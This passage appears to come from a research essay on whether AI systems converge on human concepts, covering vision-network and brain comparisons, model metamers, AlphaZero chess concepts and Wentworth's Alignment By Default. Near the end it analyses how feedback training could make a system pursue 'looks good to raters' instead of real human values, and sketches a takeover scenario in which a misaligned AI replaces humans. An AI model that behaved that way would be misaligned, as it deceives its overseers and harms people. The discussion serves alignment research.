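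Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier. They used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. For the network, they calculated 20 million choices from a late layer's activity in response to 24,102 photographs of the same objects. From each set of choices, they inferred a short list of dimensions that would predict it. No object could have a negative strength on any dimension, and the method favoured describing each object with only a few dimensions.

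The human choices yielded 68 dimensions and the network's 70. The two resulting tables of object similarities correlated at 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variance in the other. A few pairs of dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80.

The human and network dimensions differed mainly in type. Raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people judged most of the human ones to be semantic, such as "food-related". More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed visual and semantic properties. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captioned images.

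Even dimensions that looked alike could differ in detail. Both people and the network had one that seemed to mean "animal", but some animals scored very low on the network's version, while cages and mesh scored high. The usual interpretability methods did not reveal this. When Mahner and colleagues generated images to maximise a dimension, or mapped which parts of a photograph affected it, the results seemed to confirm the labels people had given. This is a problem for the claim that AI concepts will be legible, because a label that fits a feature's strongest examples may fit its other examples poorly.

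Language models seem to match people more closely. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from language models, including multimodal models, which also accept images. These choices yielded 66 interpretable dimensions, which grouped objects by meaning much as people do. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in brain regions that specialise in faces, bodies and places. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), the multimodal models made choices more consistent with people's than the other models did.

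An earlier analysis of human choices also found 66 dimensions, which *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used to predict brain activity. This match means little because Mahner and colleagues got 68 from the same human data with a slightly different method. Du and colleagues say the models' representations are not identical to human ones.

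Language models may do better here because people's categories are already in the text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concept representations learned from text alone predict human judgements and align with brain activity. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* gives similar evidence from a controlled comparison of vision networks with the same design, training images and random seeds. Networks trained to match a language model's representations fitted people's similarity judgements better than networks trained to predict category labels. So networks trained on the same images can become more or less human-like depending on what they learn to predict, and Ziyin and Chuang's theorem doesn't cover this difference.

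### Predicting brain activity from a network

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same images or text. They usually record the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each voxel, they find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicts the voxel's response, with a penalty on large weights. They then test the prediction on items they left out of the fitting. The correlation between the predicted and measured responses is the network's brain score.

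This is a lenient test. If "green" is prominent in a network and "tree" is faint, the fitted weights can amplify "tree" and reduce "green". They can also be zero for anything in the network that the brain lacks. A high score shows that the network contains the information needed to predict the brain's responses, but the network may organise that information very differently from the brain.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, asked whether the factors thought to make models converge also bring them closer to the brain. If models and brains both approach the same representation of reality, then models that are larger, trained on more tasks or given more kinds of input should predict brain activity better. The researchers reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and judged how well each one fitted these predictions.

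The evidence on size is mixed. One of the studies found that each doubling of model size raised brain scores by about the same amount. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained language models with untrained models of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A larger model provides more numbers to predict from, whether or not it has learned anything, much as wide layers inflate CKA. Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already gave a nearly maximal match to the brain. Further gains in text prediction didn't improve that match.

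Training on more tasks had a small effect at most. Fine-tuning models to follow many kinds of instruction raised their brain scores by 6% on average in one study, but another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. More kinds of input helped most consistently, although in one study the benefit appeared in language and social regions and not in visual ones. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the hypothesis. That seems fair for kinds of input, but it seems to overstate the evidence on model size.

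### Better networks and worse matches

These factors are hard to separate by reviewing existing models, because large models usually differ from small ones in their training too. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) therefore trained versions of one vision model, DINOv3, from scratch. DINOv3 learns without labels, so they could train it on pictures that nobody had sorted into everyday categories.

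Training roughly tripled the average brain score. Size mattered much less. A network with 21 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) scored 0.096 and one with 1.1 billion scored 0.107, a small but statistically significant difference. The improvement was greater in high-level regions than in the early visual cortex. The networks came to match sensory regions first and prefrontal regions, at the front of the brain, much later.

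Raugel and colleagues also trained three copies of the same network on 10 million images each, one on the kind of photographs people take, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three matched the brain better as training went on, which is some of the best evidence that human choices of subject aren't the only reason for the likeness. The three sets of images share low-level statistics, and these seem to be enough for a partial match, as we would expect if training on many kinds of image produces edge detectors. But the network trained on human photographs matched the brain best, in both early and high-level visual regions. Some of that advantage may come from the test, because the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday scenes.

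Linsley and colleagues came to a less encouraging conclusion in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023). They reported that networks optimised for performance have been getting worse as models of the inferotemporal cortex, a late part of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) takes up the same theme.

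These findings needn't contradict those of Raugel and colleagues, who kept the training objective and the basic design fixed. Engineers who compete for accuracy also change the design and the data, and they keep whatever raises the test score, including cues that brains don't use. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) may explain what happens inside the networks. Chen and Bonner compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that the dimensions most networks share also best match the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

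If networks acquire this common core early, later gains in accuracy could come from dimensions specific to each network. The match with the brain would then rise at first and later level off or fall. This still needs a direct test, but it fits two of the other results. Raugel and colleagues found that the brain score reached half its final value after about 2% of training, and Hosseini and colleagues found that language models also came close to their best match early in training. Chen and Bonner's result supports convergence, because the dimensions that networks have in common are the ones they share with humans. It also suggests that current brain comparisons are coarse, if fewer than ten dimensions are enough to do well on them.

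### Images that only the network recognises

Brain scores can't show which differences a network ignores. For example, the neuron from the first section, with weights of 0.2 for greenness and 0.4 for leafiness, has an activity of 1 both for a picture with greenness 1 and leafiness 2 and for a picture with greenness 5 and leafiness 0. If later layers receive only this neuron's output, they can't distinguish the two pictures.

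Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such pictures in full-sized networks. They called them model metamers, after the physically different mixtures of light that look the same colour to us. The construction works like training in reverse, because the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

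1. Show the network a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog, and record the activity of one layer.
2. Start a second image as random noise.
3. Use gradient descent to change the second image's pixels until it produces nearly the same activity in that layer.
4. Check that the match is far closer than for two random images, and that the network gives both images the same label.

Every later layer then responds to the two images in nearly the same way, because it receives nearly the same input. If the network ignores only what people ignore, the second image should still look like a dog to people.

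Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and people could usually recognise them. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance by the last layer, even though the networks classified these images as well as the originals. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. All ten standard vision networks showed this decline, including five trained on larger datasets, and so did two networks that recognised spoken words.

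Four of the first five networks that Feather and colleagues tested then ranked first, second, fourth and eleventh on a standard benchmark for predicting brain activity. Across 26 vision networks, how well a network predicted brain activity did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised its metamers.

Learning without labels didn't solve the problem, and neither did training on altered images that made networks rely more on shape than on texture. Adversarial training helped most. It adds small perturbations to the training images, chosen to make the network misclassify them, and trains the network to label them correctly anyway. Even then, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images.

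The metamers also usually failed to transfer to other networks, which generally couldn't classify late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that people recognised were mostly the ones that other networks recognised. The failed transfer counts against the idea that whole networks converge, since each network doesn't respond to some differences that the others respond to. But the overlap with human recognition supports Chen and Bonner's finding that whatever networks share tends to be closer to human perception.

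Human brains may also have such quirks. Nobody can build a metamer for one person's visual cortex, because that would require access to all its connections and responses, so we don't know whether one person's metamer for a dog would look like noise to another. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and changes to a network's design greatly reduce the quirks, so they aren't inevitable in a system that recognises things. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people don't have them.

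This evidence doesn't contradict the natural latent theorem, which assumes that two agents make the same predictions about the same data. Photographs almost never look like the noise in a metamer, so two systems can agree about every photograph and still disagree about images that no camera would produce. That disagreement matters for the pointers problem. If somebody asked an AI system to produce trees and judged its success by a network's "tree" response, the system might find that a noisy image scored as well as a real tree.

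Newer work confirms the basic effect but qualifies it. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but metamers made to match several networks at once could look natural, as we would expect if each network has its own quirks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also found that other networks had trouble recognising late-layer metamers of standard networks. However, a gradient-free search found different images that the standard networks also treated as equivalent to the original photograph. These images were further from the photograph, but other networks recognised them much more easily.

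So a network's late layers are insensitive to some differences that are meaningful to other networks and to some that aren't, and the search method affects which ones researchers find. This doesn't undermine the original result, because one unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that a network is insensitive to something people notice. Both newer studies tested vision networks, so they don't show how far the problem extends to large multimodal models.

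### Training networks on human judgements

If networks don't organise objects as we do, researchers can train them to. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started with the 4.7 million choices made by 12,340 people. They fitted a linear transformation, plus a constant shift, that made a large vision model's representations predict these choices and how uncertain people were about them. The transformed model agreed with people on 61.7% of new choices. Because people disagree with one another, no model could have scored above about 66.7%.

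Muttenthaler and colleagues then used this model as a teacher, fine-tuning other vision networks to reproduce its judgements of 10 million triplets of photographs. To test these networks, they collected new human choices at three levels. Coarse choices involved objects from broadly different categories, fine choices involved objects within one category, and boundary choices involved two objects of one class and one of another. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time.

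| Level | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–57.7%, with one at 62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 82.0–93.7% for classifiers and most image–text models, 70.4% for a captioning model | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The networks could exceed the agreement among people because the correct answer was the majority's choice, and individuals often depart from the majority.

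The most striking result is the 36.1% from an ordinary image classifier, which was barely better than chance at judging which broad categories belonged together. Classifiers were still about as good as people at telling one class from another. In this classifier's representation, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, they were closer to other animals.

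The networks' uncertainty also became more human-like. Before training, it was almost unrelated to how long people took to make coarse choices, but afterwards the correlation was about 0.5. The networks also classified new images more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons when given only one labelled example of each class. Their accuracy on photographs that networks tend to misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

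Larger multimodal models didn't solve the problem by themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models since replaced by newer ones, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision networks before those were trained on human judgements. Both did much worse than the networks that had received this training.

This is evidence against convergence on human concepts by default, at least in vision. If the world alone led networks to learn our hierarchy of categories, they wouldn't need millions of human choices to learn it. The networks' representations also differed from one another before the training and became much more alike afterwards. The later similarity isn't evidence of natural convergence, because the networks all had the same teacher.

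On the other hand, the teacher needed only a linear transformation, which can strengthen, weaken and mix what a network already represents but can't add new information about an image. In the example of the oaks and the parrot, doubling "tree" and halving "green" is enough to make the network's choice match the human one. Much of what people use to compare objects was therefore already in the large vision model, but weighted differently than people weight it. This fits the weak version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which our concepts are among those a network learns.

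The gains on other tasks suggest that the human emphasis isn't arbitrary, since a mere convention would be unlikely to help a network learn a new class from one example. But people also chose the classes in those tests, so a more human network may just have been better at matching human categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that judgements of similarity may vary between individuals and cultures, which would leave no single human standard to converge on. People may also give "animal" so much weight partly because they have bodies that need food and can be eaten, unlike a network trained on photographs.

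## AlphaZero: concepts learned without human data

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from text that people wrote or photographs that people took, so their human-like concepts may be copies of ours. DeepMind's program AlphaZero lets researchers rule out copying in at least one subject, chess. It started with random weights and the rules, learned by playing against itself, and never saw a human game. It had the same rules and goal as human players, so if it learned the same concepts, the game itself is the most likely reason.

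AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The search follows many sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and chooses a move. Gradient descent trains the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games, with no reward for playing like a person.

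### Reading a concept from the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts. A linear probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activity that predicts a concept. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and we want to predict a score for king safety. One position produces the activity (2, 1) and another produces (1, 3), and both have a score of 5. Weights of 2 and 1 give the correct score for both. If the same weights also predict the scores of thousands of new positions, the probe has succeeded.

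The scores came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that judges positions with hand-written functions for properties such as king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and material (the total value of the pieces). McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they fitted a separate probe to every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

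A chess position completely determines its king safety score, so the raw board already contains the information. The probe tests whether the network represents that information in a form that can be used to compute the score with a weighted sum. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network with random weights. These probes usually did poorly, so the successes on the trained network reflect something it had learned.

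### When the concepts appeared

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, their scores rose quickly across roughly the first ten of the network's twenty main layers, then levelled off in the later layers. A longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that probes could explain more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's total score, which combines its separate judgements.

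McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the piece weights approached the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight or bishop about three. When they used broader concepts, material and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became detectable only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from about 32,000.

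Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached a similar view before seeing these results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that AlphaZero evaluated material crudely at step 16,000 and well at step 32,000, and that later versions improved mainly in evaluating attacks on the king.

AlphaZero didn't retrace the history of human chess, however. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the same move, and players gradually adopted a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero started with equal probabilities for all twenty possible first moves and then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the historical games come from fairly expert players while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner. But if the two did reach similar piece values by different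 routes, that supports convergence.

Separate training runs also differed from one another. In the Ruy Lopez opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as much. The piece values, however, were close to the conventional ones across three runs. So the runs agreed where one answer is clearly better and differed where none is, as we would expect if the agreement comes from the game.

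### What the probes missed

According to the preprint, some concepts matched poorly, including threats and many features of pawns. The match with Stockfish's threats function improved during training, then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. Late in training, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers.

A mismatch doesn't always mean the network lacks the concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all twelve of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to anticipate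 the capture. If they are right, how a system evaluates who is ahead depends partly on how it searches.

A successful probe doesn't show that AlphaZero uses a concept, or even represents it. For example, kings are usually safer once the queens are off the board, so a probe could predict king safety fairly well from a layer that tracked only the queens. Testing the probe on new positions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same correlation holds there. And if a layer does represent king safety, later layers may not use it. The preprint acknowledges both problems. The probes measured AlphaZero's activity without changing it, but to find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activity and see whether its output changes, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they replaced "spider" with "ant" in a language model.

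Predicting AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts comes closer to testing whether the network uses those concepts, but it still only shows correlation. The network seems to represent one concept, Stockfish's imbalance score, without using it much. This score adjusts the value of pieces for particular combinations. Probes could read it from the early layers but not from the last main layer, and it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluations.

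### Searching for concepts that people lack

Probes find only the concepts researchers think to look for. Since the scores levelled off halfway through the network, the later layers must be choosing moves or computing something the researchers didn't probe for. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activity into recurring patterns without using any labels, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

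Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched those layers for concepts that human players don't have. Their method had five steps:

1. Take two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collect positions where they disagree about the best move. These positions probably require something that AlphaZero learned late.
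2. For each position, record the line of play that the search chose and several that it rejected.
3. Look for a list of weights, mostly zeros, whose weighted sum of a layer's activity is higher at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of the rejected ones. This list is a candidate concept. Reversing the condition finds things that AlphaZero avoids.
4. Test whether the candidate is teachable. Find other positions that fit it, and train an early version of AlphaZero to copy the full version's moves in some of them. Then check whether the student also improves on the rest.
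5. Test whether the candidate is novel. Try to rebuild its list of weights from the main patterns of activity that human games produce in the network, then from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. Keep the candidate only if AlphaZero's games always give the better fit.

As an example of step 3, suppose a layer has two neurons. Their activities are (3, 1) and then (4, 1) along the chosen line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 0) along a rejected line. If the weighted sum must be at least 1 higher for the chosen line each time, the smallest weights that work are 0.5 and 0. The candidate concept is then whatever the first neuron responds to.

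The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. The student improved much more after training on positions that shared a concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

As further evidence that there was something new to find, Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions of activity that AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games each produced in the network. In the last main layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the grandmasters' games 7,857, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The researchers treat this count as only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

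Both the count and the novelty test rely on how AlphaZero's network represents human games, which isn't the same as what human players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play, perhaps because opponents avoid it, so a concept could pass the novelty test without being new to people. The best evidence that these concepts were unfamiliar is how badly grandmasters did on them.

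### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

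| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because the usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles. At that minimum, the average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

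A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. No grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, as the AI student did. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have primed the grandmasters to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves, but AlphaZero's style is unusual enough that a few dozen examples could have taught the grandmasters what kind of answer to expect. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), discusses a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn and mentions overthinking as a possible factor. Schut and colleagues call the experiment only a proof of concept.

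### What the grandmasters learned

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop further forward first, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the cover around Black's king. In the line that followed, White gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop but had the better position. If the pawn had stayed back, the same sacrifice would have lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

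The grandmaster missed both ideas, but went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two after studying the concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that this description may not capture it fully, and that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

This supports a weaker kind of legibility than the argument from Hebbian learning needs, because the grandmasters seem to have learned part of a skill from examples, not a statement of what the concept means. Similarly, Wentworth points out that people can refer to the DNA that trees share without being able to spell it out. Teaching by example could still be useful where no good description exists. But these pupils were among the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues chose them because they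 suspected nobody else could learn the concepts this way.

It is also debatable whether the concepts are new. Strong players already know each idea in the bishop puzzle, including provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. Schut and colleagues say what's new is how AlphaZero combines such ideas and when it applies them. They speculate that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, AlphaZero differs from people partly in emphasis, as Muttenthaler and colleagues found with vision models. A new combination can still count as a concept, and the one in the bishop puzzle improved another version of AlphaZero.

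### From the chessboard to the world

A forum post, *ASoT Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero*, takes the probe results as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because AlphaZero arrived at fairly interpretable concepts without human data. This interpretation seems right for basic concepts such as material, which AlphaZero couldn't have copied from humans. Hebbian learning can't explain them either, since AlphaZero learned by gradient descent. But the later layers remain unexplained and grandmasters missed some of the puzzles, which counts against the strong version of the hypothesis and fits the weak version better.

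Chess makes convergence easier than the open world does. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that two agents agree on how to divide the world into parts, and in chess the board and pieces provide that division. Nothing is hidden, the rules never change, and both people and AlphaZero try to predict who will win. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, networks that learn to predict different things needn't converge, and outside a game, people and AI systems often predict different things. People also invented chess and kept playing it for centuries, which they probably wouldn't have done if they couldn't understand it, so it may suit human concepts unusually well.

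New concepts are also easier to check in chess. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ratings measure skill objectively, and frontier science and medicine have no such measure. The grandmasters in their study could compare every answer with a move from a program that reliably beats the best human players. A doctor who learned a new concept from an AI system might have to wait years to find out whether it helped patients.

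## Human values and other concepts that may depend on the observer

Shared concepts of trees and chess positions would do little for alignment if AI systems lacked the concepts that safety depends on. Human values may be the most important of these, but they are a hard case because people disagree about them far more than about trees, nobody has a good definition of them, and they depend partly on what humans are like.

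### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how an AI system might come to pursue human values without special effort by alignment researchers. Engineers would first train a network to predict a large amount of unlabelled data, and the network might form a concept of human values in the process. They would then train a second system on feedback about what people want, and give it access to the first network. The easiest way for the second system to match the feedback might be to use the first network's concept of human values.

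A system could predict people's behaviour accurately without representing their values in a form that a second system could use. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict all their behaviour, but their values would be as hard to find in the simulation as in the people themselves. The second system needs something it can pick out easily, such as a neuron or a direction of activity, which some image networks have for trees. Wentworth thought that networks trained on prediction would represent people in a similarly compact way, because they can't keep track of every molecule.

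Wentworth argued that human values can be a natural abstraction even if, as critics object, they are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree is an evolved jumble too, he answered, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He granted that values are a property of humans, not objects, and compared them to the branching pattern of a tree. But an observer can see how a tree branches, and has to infer people's values from behaviour that often conflicts with them.

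Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive networks would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that the rest of the plan would work. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%. He put the chance of long-term success at perhaps half that. Long-term success would require the first aligned system to help align its successors.

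In the comments on the post, Wentworth wrote that he was fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, not about quantum fields or random sets of atoms. He was much less confident about the values themselves, because they vary more between cultures. He said almost everyone he had talked to about this had missed the distinction, and readers generally took the post to claim that the values themselves are a natural abstraction. The 70% estimate was about whether networks would represent the values simply, which he thought might happen even if natural abstractions turned out to be the wrong way to think about the subject.

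Suppose two villagers disagree about whether to clear a forest for farmland. They share the concepts of forest, farm and hunger, and an AI system with the same concepts could represent what each of them wants. It would distinguish a real forest from a papier-mâché one, so having natural concepts as the inputs to human values would solve much of the pointers problem. But these concepts wouldn't determine how the system should weigh the forest against the food.

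One reviewer of the post doubted that "human values" refers to a single thing. It could mean whatever an ideal philosopher would endorse after very long reflection, but the reviewer wouldn't recognise that from ten examples. It could also mean what people ordinarily mean by the phrase, which a network could learn from text whether or not natural abstractions exist, but which is full of contradictions. The reviewer expected that an AI system which maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the words would produce many displays of virtue and do little good.

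### Why training may find a proxy instead

Feedback is only a proxy for what people value. Wentworth's plan requires the second system to predict the feedback using its concept of human values, and not to discover that a model of how people produced the feedback would predict it better.

For example, suppose raters label outcomes as good or bad. In 2% of cases something hidden misleads them, and they also press the wrong button 10% of the time. The system can choose between two concepts, "good for people" and "looks good to raters", which disagree only in the misleading cases. With 20 labels, the chance that none of these cases comes up is about two in three. The labels then fit both concepts equally well, and the system may settle on the one it represents more simply. With 10,000 labels, there are about 200 misleading cases, and about 180 of their labels will fit "looks good to raters" better.

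Using only 20 labels isn't a safe solution, though, because the labels may also fit "expensive" or "popular". The feedback has to be good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal how people produced it. Wentworth acknowledged that feedback meeting both conditions may not exist.

A commenter added that a network good at predicting people would also have concepts of what various groups *say* about values. If the feedback comes from what people say, at least one of these concepts is likely to fit the feedback better than the values themselves do. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected the plan to fail most of the time even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was true. The objection gets stronger as networks improve, because learning more about people includes learning more about raters.

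Trial and error might not fix this. If developers try many kinds of feedback and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they are again selecting for what looks good to them. Wentworth thought the most likely failure was this kind of deception, which can happen without the system intending it.

### The disagreement with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic than Wentworth. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looked for the smallest change to his beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's view. His best guess was giving up the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written that an AI system doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts we use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

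Wentworth thinks that if this is true, a 99% chance of doom is reasonable. In a simplified version of his argument, people build AI systems that are far better than humans at pursuing goals, and our concepts have no faithful translation into theirs. Developers then can't give a system human values or even reliable instructions. A system that cares about "humans" has its own version of the concept, and may replace us with something that fits that version and uses fewer resources. Interpretability research doesn't help much, because it can find only rough correlates of our concepts. In a more realistic version, a translation exists but is so long that developers would need extreme precision to build our concepts into a system.

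Wentworth gave a probability of about 10–20% that Yudkowsky is right about this. (It is a coincidence that the range matches the one in his earlier post.)

In the comments, Yudkowsky took a less sweeping position than Wentworth had attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects larger differences between human and AI concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. An AI system might have no concept of "easy to understand", for example, because easiness isn't in the environment and the system may have nothing like effort. He considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

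The two agree on more than the title suggests. Both expect AI systems to share many of our concepts of the physical world, and Wentworth is unsure about human values. They differ mainly over concepts that depend on what humans are like.

One commenter replied to Yudkowsky's point about reflection that human minds are part of an AI system's environment. Human behaviour depends on how humans work, just as human values do, so a system that has to predict people will need to represent whatever drives them. "Easy to understand" may not describe anything in the system's own thinking, but a system that writes textbooks has to predict which pages will confuse students. This is a good reason to expect some concept of human values in a system that deals with people a lot. It is a weaker reason to expect one in a system that mostly designs reactors, and it gives no reason for either system to adopt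 those values.

### A game with different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues more broadly that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar, and that the world itself contributes little. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one, and a tarantula won't understand "Bulgaria" no matter how much history it is exposed to.

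The post's best example is a game on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, it could store two instructions for each of the 36 pixels, or 72 in all. If training penalises long programs, System A will do better with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which need only four instructions. System B has the same senses and the same limits on memory, but it scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central square. It will probably learn "rim" and "centre" instead.

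If convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems will have identical concepts, which would be true but not very interesting.

Wentworth replied in the comments that only the surroundings need to be mostly the same. He argued that different senses can delay convergence but don't prevent it, since humans can't see infrared or radio waves but found those concepts useful once they had the technology. Another commenter pointed out that deaf-blind people can use the same concepts as everyone else, and that some even follow speech by touch. Wentworth also said that if two systems with different limits and goals failed to converge, this would falsify the hypothesis, as long as both had developed fairly general abilities. In his view, any environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and a weaker system uses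 only some of them, while a very capable one needs nearly all because reasoning without them is either wrong or enormously inefficient.

This position is coherent, but the condition about general abilities makes it hard to test, because a defender can explain any failure to converge by saying that one of the systems wasn't general enough. The claim that the set is discrete is easier to check. Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable features in GPT-2 that divided up the same region differently in each run, which is evidence against a discrete set. The autoencoders may be at fault, but a continuum of possible concepts would also produce this result.

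The pixel game is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the pixels start out random, none of them helps to predict another, so the starting board contains no natural latent for either system to find. All the useful concepts come from the scoring rules. In the real world, many things can be used to predict one another, so a system has reason to learn the concept "tree" whatever its goals.

But if human values resemble a scoring rule more than a tree, the game is a good model of them. "Good" would then be like "top half", a concept that matters only to players with a particular goal. A commenter suggested putting both systems on the same board. System A would have to predict system B's moves, so it would learn "rim" and "centre" as well, but it would still keep turning the top half black.

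### Does temperature depend on the observer?

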